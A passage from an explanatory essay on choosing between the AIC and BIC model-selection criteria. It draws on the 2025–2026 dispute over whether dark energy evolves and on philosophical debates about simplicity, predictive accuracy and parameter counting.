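Nearby supernovae are a particular concern. DES-SN5YR contains 194 of them, taken from older surveys. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (Capozziello, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) found a brightness offset of about 0.043 magnitudes, or 4%, between these supernovae and the distant ones. Removing the nearby supernovae reduced the preference for changing dark energy from 3.7 to 1.9 sigma when DESI and CMB data were included. Capozziello and colleagues conclude that the nearby supernovae biased the result. The offset supports that view, but the drop in significance is weaker evidence. Recent changes in the expansion are detected by comparing nearby with distant supernovae, so removing the nearby ones would weaken a real signal too.

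Ong and colleagues go further and conclude that the earlier preference for evolving dark energy came from the calibration error. Their own figures don't fully support this. Union3 still gives odds of 4 to 1 for the evolving model, and the corrected DES catalogue gives even odds. Chaudhary and colleagues report that 1,363 of Union3's 2,087 supernovae are also in Pantheon+, yet the odds are for the evolving model with Union3 and against it with Pantheon+. How the supernovae are treated may therefore matter as much as which ones a catalogue includes.

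The result also depends on which other data are used and how they are analyzed. When Ong and colleagues replaced one standard analysis of the CMB measurements with another, ln B for DESI and the CMB rose from −0.57 to +0.48. Xu and colleagues found the evidence from the CMB and DESI inconclusive, but when they replaced DESI with distances from an older galaxy survey, the evidence moderately favored constant dark energy.

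### The state of the dispute in late 2026

In September 2026, an international team led from the University of Queensland released the largest supernova catalogue so far. It contains 2,884 type Ia supernovae (Williams, 2026, *A New Catalog of Close to 3,000 Supernova Challenges Theories*). Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, quotes the view that there is now "more evidence that dark energy may change over time". In the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, however, Баюшкина (2026) describes the signs of change as weak, and says that the evolving model fits slightly better but that the results do not yet amount to a discovery (*Ученые проверили главную теорию о темной энергии*, "Scientists have tested the main theory of dark energy").

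The Dark Energy Survey's final results followed in November. They "don't quite fit the leading theory of cosmology", according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). The same day, *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quoted the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

More data should settle the disagreement about criteria. If the 3.1-sigma preference from DESI and the CMB reflects a real change in dark energy, doubling the information would raise the expected drop from 12.5 to about 23, while doubling the number of data points would raise BIC's threshold by only 1.4. A drop of 23 would be enough for every criterion in the first table except BIC with n counting individual galaxies. If the preference is due to chance, the drop should tend to shrink. A calibration error would also make the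 drop grow as the random errors shrink, so cosmologists have to find such errors by checking the measurements against one another.

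## What choosing a criterion commits a scientist to

More data may settle the argument over dark energy, but a scientist with a finished data set has to choose a criterion now. The calculations so far show which criterion does better for a given number and strength of real effects. Scientists rarely know either, so they have to defend their choice on other grounds, and philosophers disagree about what those grounds can be.

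### Simplicity as a means to prediction

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought AIC into the philosophy of science with a 1994 paper on why simpler theories predict better. They used the criterion to answer an old question: why should a theory's simplicity count in its favor? Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, describe the framework behind their answer, which runs roughly as follows:

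1. A scientist fits a model to one data set in order to predict others from the same source. The model's predictive accuracy is the log-likelihood that its best-fitting member gives to new data, averaged over all the data sets that might have served for fitting and for testing.
2. As Akaike showed, the fit to the old data overstates this accuracy by an average of k in large samples, so AIC multiplied by −½ is an approximately unbiased estimate of it.
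3. If two models fit equally well, the one with fewer parameters therefore has the higher estimated accuracy.

The argument does not assume that nature is simple, and it allows a scientist to prefer a model known to be false. In the running example, leaving out a true effect of 0.1 improved predictions at n = 150, so a scientist who only wants good predictions has no reason to include it.

The argument applies to fewer cases than Forster and Sober hoped. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, objects that they moved too quickly from curve fitting to cases such as the choice between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's. AIC's penalty corrects for fitting random noise, but the appeal of Copernicus's simpler system does not depend essentially on noise.

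Step 1 also requires the new data to come from the same probability distribution as the old. Moll, Steel and Montgomery, in *AIC and the challenge of complexity*, use a case from ecology to argue that this requirement often fails for predictions of future observations. Wayne Myrvold and William Harper had earlier pointed to cases in which AIC picks hypotheses that extrapolate badly. Norton replies that we can expect to extrapolate successfully only if the true hypothesis lies within the models considered. Norton thereby defends the mathematics but concedes that AIC offers no guarantee to an ecologist predicting how a population will respond to conditions nobody has observed.

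The best-known objection to AIC is that it is inconsistent. Forster (2002), in *The new science of simplicity*, answers that AIC still converges on the most predictively accurate hypothesis, even if it does not select the smallest true model. Suppose x2 has no effect and the sample in the running example grows to 1.5 million. AIC will still include x2 in 15.7% of samples, but its estimated coefficient will then be only about 0.003 or 0.004 in size, so the fitted equation will be almost exactly right. This answers the objection for anyone who wants accurate predictions, but not for someone who wants to know whether x2 matters, since AIC will still sometimes include it.

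In 1994 Forster and Sober advocated AIC, but by 2002 Forster held that no criterion is best under all conditions. In his later view, BIC does better when extra parameters barely reduce bias, and AIC does better when the reduction in bias outweighs the added variance. Since the biases are usually unknown, he treats the criteria as ways of managing risk in finite samples, not as general solutions to the problem of induction. The earlier results for ten candidate predictors support him, since the criterion that predicted better changed from BIC to AIC when the number of real effects reached three.

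### Models built to look simple

Counting parameters is easy to abuse. The large model in the running example estimated the coefficient of x2 at −0.08. Suppose a scientist proposes a "new" model that fixes the coefficient at that value. The new model has no more parameters than the one with x1 alone, but it fits as well as the large model. The scientist could fix every parameter at its estimate in the same way.

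| Model | k | Deviance | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 736.10 | 742.10 | 751.13 |
| x1 and x2 | 4 | 735.94 | 743.94 | 755.98 |
| x1 and x2, with x2's coefficient fixed | 3 | 735.94 | 741.94 | 750.97 |
| x1 and x2, with everything fixed | 0 | 735.94 | 735.94 | 735.94 |

Both criteria now rank models with the useless variable higher. Forster and Sober called this the sub-family problem and recognized that it affects any method that measures simplicity by counting adjustable parameters.

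Forster and Sober's solution is to compare the score to a reading from a kitchen scale. If someone adds 10 kg to the reading when a coin lands heads and subtracts 10 kg when it lands tails, the result is right on average, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that this result is too high. Forster and Sober argue that the AIC of a model with fixed parameters is also right on average, but that we know it is too favorable when someone copied the parameters from the best fit.

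Fatollahi and Alishahi think this solution is too broad. If a theory had predicted a coefficient of −0.08 before anyone collected the data, the close fit would be good evidence for the theory, yet Forster and Sober's reasoning seems to imply that its score is unreliable too. Fatollahi and Alishahi propose instead that every candidate must be on the list for a reason independent of the current data. A scientist can break this rule by building a model after seeing the data, or by adding many models that nobody had a reason to consider.

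In a Bayesian analysis the rule follows from the priors, because a value that nobody had reason to single out has a prior probability of zero, which no fit can raise. AIC has no priors, so the scientist has to enforce the rule separately. The rule also explains why AIC overfitted when LaMont and Wiggins always added the largest remaining wave.

In a related objection, Scott De Vito argued in 1997 that AIC is subject to puzzles like Nelson Goodman's "grue", an invented color word for things that are green if first examined before some date and blue otherwise. Such puzzles suggest that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Forster replied in 1999 that redescribing a model cannot change the dimension of its parameter space. He is right about any single model, but vocabulary still affects which models a scientist thinks of. A straight line in x and a straight line in log x have the same number of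 parameters, and neither criterion determines which of them should be among the candidates.

### Can the smaller model be more probable?

Forster and Sober also used the puzzle about nested models to argue against the Bayesian approach. The large model contains the small one, so it is at least as probable whatever the data. It is then hard to see how a Bayesian could prefer the small model for being more probable.

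The usual response is to redefine the large model so that β2 can take any value except zero. Forster and Sober object that scientists were comparing the original models, not the redefined ones. Fatollahi and Alishahi consider the objection fair and know of no fully satisfactory answer.

The redefinition is still useful to a scientist who asks whether x2 has any effect. It leaves BIC unchanged, because a smooth prior gives zero probability to any single value of β2. In the running example, BIC's odds of 11 to 1 mean a probability of about 92% that β2 is zero and 8% that it is not. The large model as first defined allows both, so its probability is 100%. Forster and Sober's objection applies only to the claim that the small family of curves is more probable than the family containing it, so it does not affect the 92% and 8% figures.

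Other Bayesians reject the way both criteria measure simplicity. *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, by Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, defends minimum message length, which scores a theory by the length of a message that states the theory and then uses it to encode the data. They argue that AIC can be inconsistent or even undefined, and that it does worse than minimum message length in small samples. These are reasons to prefer their method for some problems, but it too requires a prior, because the length of the message's first part depends on how probable the theory was before the data were seen.

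### When the aim is the true structure

Some scientists have nothing to predict. Norton imagines archaeologists who have mapped all the bone fragments at a site and want to know whether the fragments cluster around one point or two, which would indicate one source or two. An analyst who wants to know the number of sources has good reason to prefer a consistent criterion. Aho (2017) draws the usual contrast between AIC, which finds the best predictive model among approximations, and BIC, which approximates a Bayesian hypothesis test.

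Norton thinks this contrast undervalues AIC. The derivation he follows assumes that the true distribution lies within the model, and in that case the distribution with the highest predictive accuracy is the true one. But as Forster admits in his reply to the inconsistency objection, AIC can come close to the true distribution and still get the structure wrong, and the structure is what the archaeologists want. Their problem is also harder than the usual contrast suggests, because a model with two clusters is singular when there is really only one, so neither criterion's parameter count is reliable.

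BIC's consistency theorems assume that the true model is among the candidates. Simulations meet this condition because their designers write the true model. Some hypotheses in physics may meet it too. For example, if dark energy is a cosmological constant, w is exactly −1. But the full model also describes the measurement errors, and the calibration fault in the supernova data showed that this description was wrong. In ecology or sociology, where many influences act at once, a regression with a few variables is very unlikely to be exactly true.

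BIC can still be useful when none of the candidate models is true. Findley showed that if one of two wrong models fits better in the limit, both AIC and BIC eventually choose it. If an extra parameter brings a wrong model no closer to the truth, the improvement in fit it gives by chance normally stays bounded while BIC's penalty grows, so BIC drops the parameter. The marginal likelihood still measures how well each model predicted the data. But odds of 11 to 1 between two false models only compare those predictions, so it is a mistake to read them as the probability that either model is true.

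A scientist who uses BIC without believing that any candidate is true therefore relies on the weaker assumption that one candidate clearly stands out at the current sample size. For the exponential curve, the quadratic clearly stood out at 1,000 observations, but no polynomial did at 10,000.

### Simplicity as shorthand for background facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton denies that simplicity has any general authority. He asks us to imagine a line of footprints on a beach, left, right, left, right. We assume that one bird made them, and might defend this as the simplest explanation. Further along, hundreds of tracks cross the sand. A single bird would again be the simplest explanation, but we assume a flock. In both cases we rely on knowing that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common. Sober had reached the same view by 1988, when he wrote that an appeal to simplicity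 is "a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory."

Norton applies this view to AIC. Its penalty follows from assumptions about how the data arose, chiefly that the model contains the true hypothesis. It does not require assuming that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and it looks like a reward for simplicity only because it happens to depend on the number of parameters. In a footnote, Norton concedes that when the models do not overlap, the chief assumption must fail for all but one of them. Takeuchi's correction, described earlier, gives the penalty when that assumption fails.

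We can extend his coin example to the choice between penalties. In 100 tosses, AIC keeps the hypothesis of a fair coin if there are 43 to 57 heads, and BIC keeps it if there are 40 to 60. With 41 heads, AIC therefore gives an estimate of 41% for the chance of heads, and BIC gives 50%. If the coin came from someone's pocket, 50% is the better answer, because ordinary coins are very nearly fair. If the object is a thumbtack, which can land point up or point down, 41% is the better answer, because we have no reason to expect exactly 50%. The data and the number of parameters are the same in both cases, so we have to choose the penalty from what we know about coins and thumbtacks.

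In regression, which criterion's threshold is right depends on how many of the candidate variables have real effects and how large those effects are. With 100 observations and real effects of three standard errors, AIC's threshold is right if about 72% of the candidates have real effects, and BIC's is right if about 22% do. On Norton's view, a scientist who defends BIC by saying that simpler models are better leaves out the part of the argument that matters, the evidence that few candidates in the field have real effects.

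Sober gives simplicity a larger role in *When is the simpler theory better?*, describing two settings in which it bears on what the world is like, one involving likelihoods and the other model selection. Norton's example of the lights going out can illustrate the first. If ten bulbs fail independently, each on one evening in a thousand, the chance that all ten fail on a given evening is 1 in 10³⁰. If they share a power supply that fails as often as a single bulb, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The single cause is favored because it makes the darkness more probable, without any penalty for extra causes. The comparison still depends on facts about how often bulbs and power supplies fail, as Norton would expect.

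Norton's view is less helpful in a new field, where scientists have few background facts to draw on. He cites work by Kevin Kelly showing that preferring simpler hypotheses is an efficient way to search for the truth, and accepts this as advice about where to start. That is a reason to try small models first, but it does not settle how much a parameter must improve the fit before a scientist accepts it.

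### More parameters than data

In 2025, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues made a broader attack in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, arguing that parsimony is an unreliable proxy for what scientists want from models, such as accurate predictions, interpretability and guidance for new research. They call a model parsimonious by constraints if it can fit few patterns of data, and parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts. A model can have one kind of parsimony without the other. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, while one nonlinear model with a single parameter can trace the outline of an elephant.

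Simplifying assumptions can be wrong. Aspirin has known effects on the body, so a model that assumes it has no side effects may predict badly, even though it is sensible to assume that an untested drug does nothing until there is evidence that it works. Leaving out variables can also reverse a conclusion. LEGO sets for older children can appear more expensive than sets for younger children, cheaper, or no different in price, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces.

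Dubova and colleagues also cite a simulation in which scientists learned more from experiments chosen at random than from experiments chosen using their current models. This evidence is less direct because the simulated models were misspecified, and the link to parsimony depends on the further claim that simple models are often misspecified.

Surprisingly, a model with more parameters than data points can still predict well. In one illustration, the data come from a cubic polynomial plus noise, and the fitted polynomials have degrees 1, 3, 20 and 1,000. The straight line misses the curve, and the polynomial of degree 20 swings wildly between the points. The cubic and the polynomial of degree 1,000 both predict well. As parameters are added, the prediction error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern researchers call double descent.

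The second fall is possible because a model with enough coefficients can pass through every data point, and with still more coefficients it can do so in infinitely many ways. Common fitting methods tend to pick a smooth curve from these, such as the one with the smallest coefficients. The fitting method thus constrains the model in a way that the number of parameters does not reflect.

AIC and BIC cannot measure this benefit. If the noise variance is known, the deviance stops falling once a model fits every point exactly, but the penalty keeps rising, so the criteria rank the polynomial of degree 1,000 below any smaller one that also fits perfectly. If the analyst must estimate the variance, a perfect fit drives the estimate to zero and the likelihood to infinity, which makes the score meaningless. AICc fails too, because its denominator, n − k − 1, is zero when k = n − 1.

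Like singular models, the illustration is a good argument against measuring flexibility by the number of parameters. It is a weaker argument against simple models, since the cubic also predicted well with only four coefficients. A scientist who wanted to know which powers of x are in the true function would learn nothing from a curve that uses a thousand of them. Dubova and colleagues add that how well models with so many parameters work in entirely new settings is still an open question.

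They do not propose abandoning parsimony. They report that complex models have shown little advantage over simple ones in predicting reoffending or how vulnerable families will fare. They also suggest reversing the usual order of work by fitting a complex model first, to learn what structure the data contain, and then compressing it into a simpler one. Psychologists did something similar when they used a machine-learning model and data on about 40 million moral decisions to improve simpler theories of moral judgment. Winsberg makes a related but stronger argument in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories now that scientists have machine-learning systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

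Dubova and colleagues say in a footnote that the main goal of methods like AIC and BIC is arguably to assess predictive accuracy, and that parsimony is an automatic by-product. Norton agrees with them on this point. A critic of parsimony can therefore accept AIC's penalty in the regular models for which Akaike derived it.

### Choosing without circularity

Suppose scientists in a field use BIC because they believe few variables matter, and then cite the small models it selects as confirmation. This is circular, and the models may be about the same size even if the belief is false. With ten candidate predictors and 100 observations, BIC selects 4.2 predictors on average when five have effects of three standard errors and the rest have none. When all ten have effects of two standard errors, it selects 4.4.

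Stating an aim only partly avoids the circle. A scientist can know whether the goal is prediction or structure without knowing how complex the truth is, but the aim only narrows the choice of criterion. In the earlier example with ten predictors, neither aim always favored the same criterion.

A scientist can choose AIC to guard against the worst case without taking a view on how complex the truth is. In the problem with one doubtful coefficient, AIC's worst error, relative to always estimating the coefficient, was the same at every sample size, while BIC's kept growing. But AIC overfits more than BIC if the truth is simple, so it may be a poor choice in a field where weak effects are rare.

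Scientists can also look outside the data set, to larger studies of similar questions, for evidence of whether effects in a field tend to be few and strong or many and weak. Those studies need to report all their estimates. If they report only the effects that passed BIC's threshold, weak effects will be missing from the evidence and the reasoning will be circular.

A scientist can also use the current data to choose the criterion, as with the parametricness index or George and Foster's empirical Bayes method. This is legitimate because the data can favor either criterion. But the index can mislead, as it did for the exponential curve, and Yang's theorem rules out a method that is both consistent and safe in the worst case. So every non-circular way of choosing a criterion depends on some assumption that the data at hand cannot fully check.

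### Reporting more than one criterion

Scientists with different prior beliefs can reach different results even when they use the same data and candidate models. According to the Field Museum's *How Do You Select The Best Statistical Model?*, Beckett Sterner and Scott Lidgard show this in *Objectivity and Underdetermination in Statistical Model Selection*.

Scientists can also report both AIC and BIC, as Forgy recommends in an online textbook. Forgy expects the two to agree more than half the time, which is right for a single doubtful parameter. With 100 observations, they disagree in about 12% of samples if the effect is zero and 28% if it is two standard errors. But with ten independent predictors, none of which has a real effect, they select exactly the same model in only about 26% of samples.

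If AIC and BIC select the same model from a list, every penalty per parameter between 2 and log n also selects it, because each model's score changes linearly with the penalty. Readers then don't need to argue about which penalty in that range is right. But the two scores use the same deviance, so they are not independent evidence. With the original supernova calibration, both favored dark energy that changes over time, and both relied on the same faulty measurements.

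When AIC and BIC disagree, Forgy advises asking whether AIC has overfitted or BIC has underfitted, but scientists cannot tell which from the scores. With one extra parameter and 100 observations, the criteria disagree when the estimate is between 1.41 and 2.15 standard errors from zero, which could reflect a weak real effect or chance. Adopting the parameter if either criterion favors it is the same as using AIC, and adopting it only if both do is the same as using BIC. Scientists who wait to see the scores and then pick the criterion that supports their favorite model have no fixed error rate.

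Scientists help readers most by publishing every candidate model's deviance and number of parameters, along with the sample size and what it counts. Readers can then apply a penalty that suits their own aims and background knowledge, and a field can avoid the errors that relying on a single criterion caused in the simulated communities. For dark energy, the essential figures are a drop of 12.5 in deviance and two extra parameters. A cosmologist who thinks that n should count survey distances and one who thinks it should count supernovae can both calculate their BIC from these figures and see that they disagree about the prior, not the measurements.
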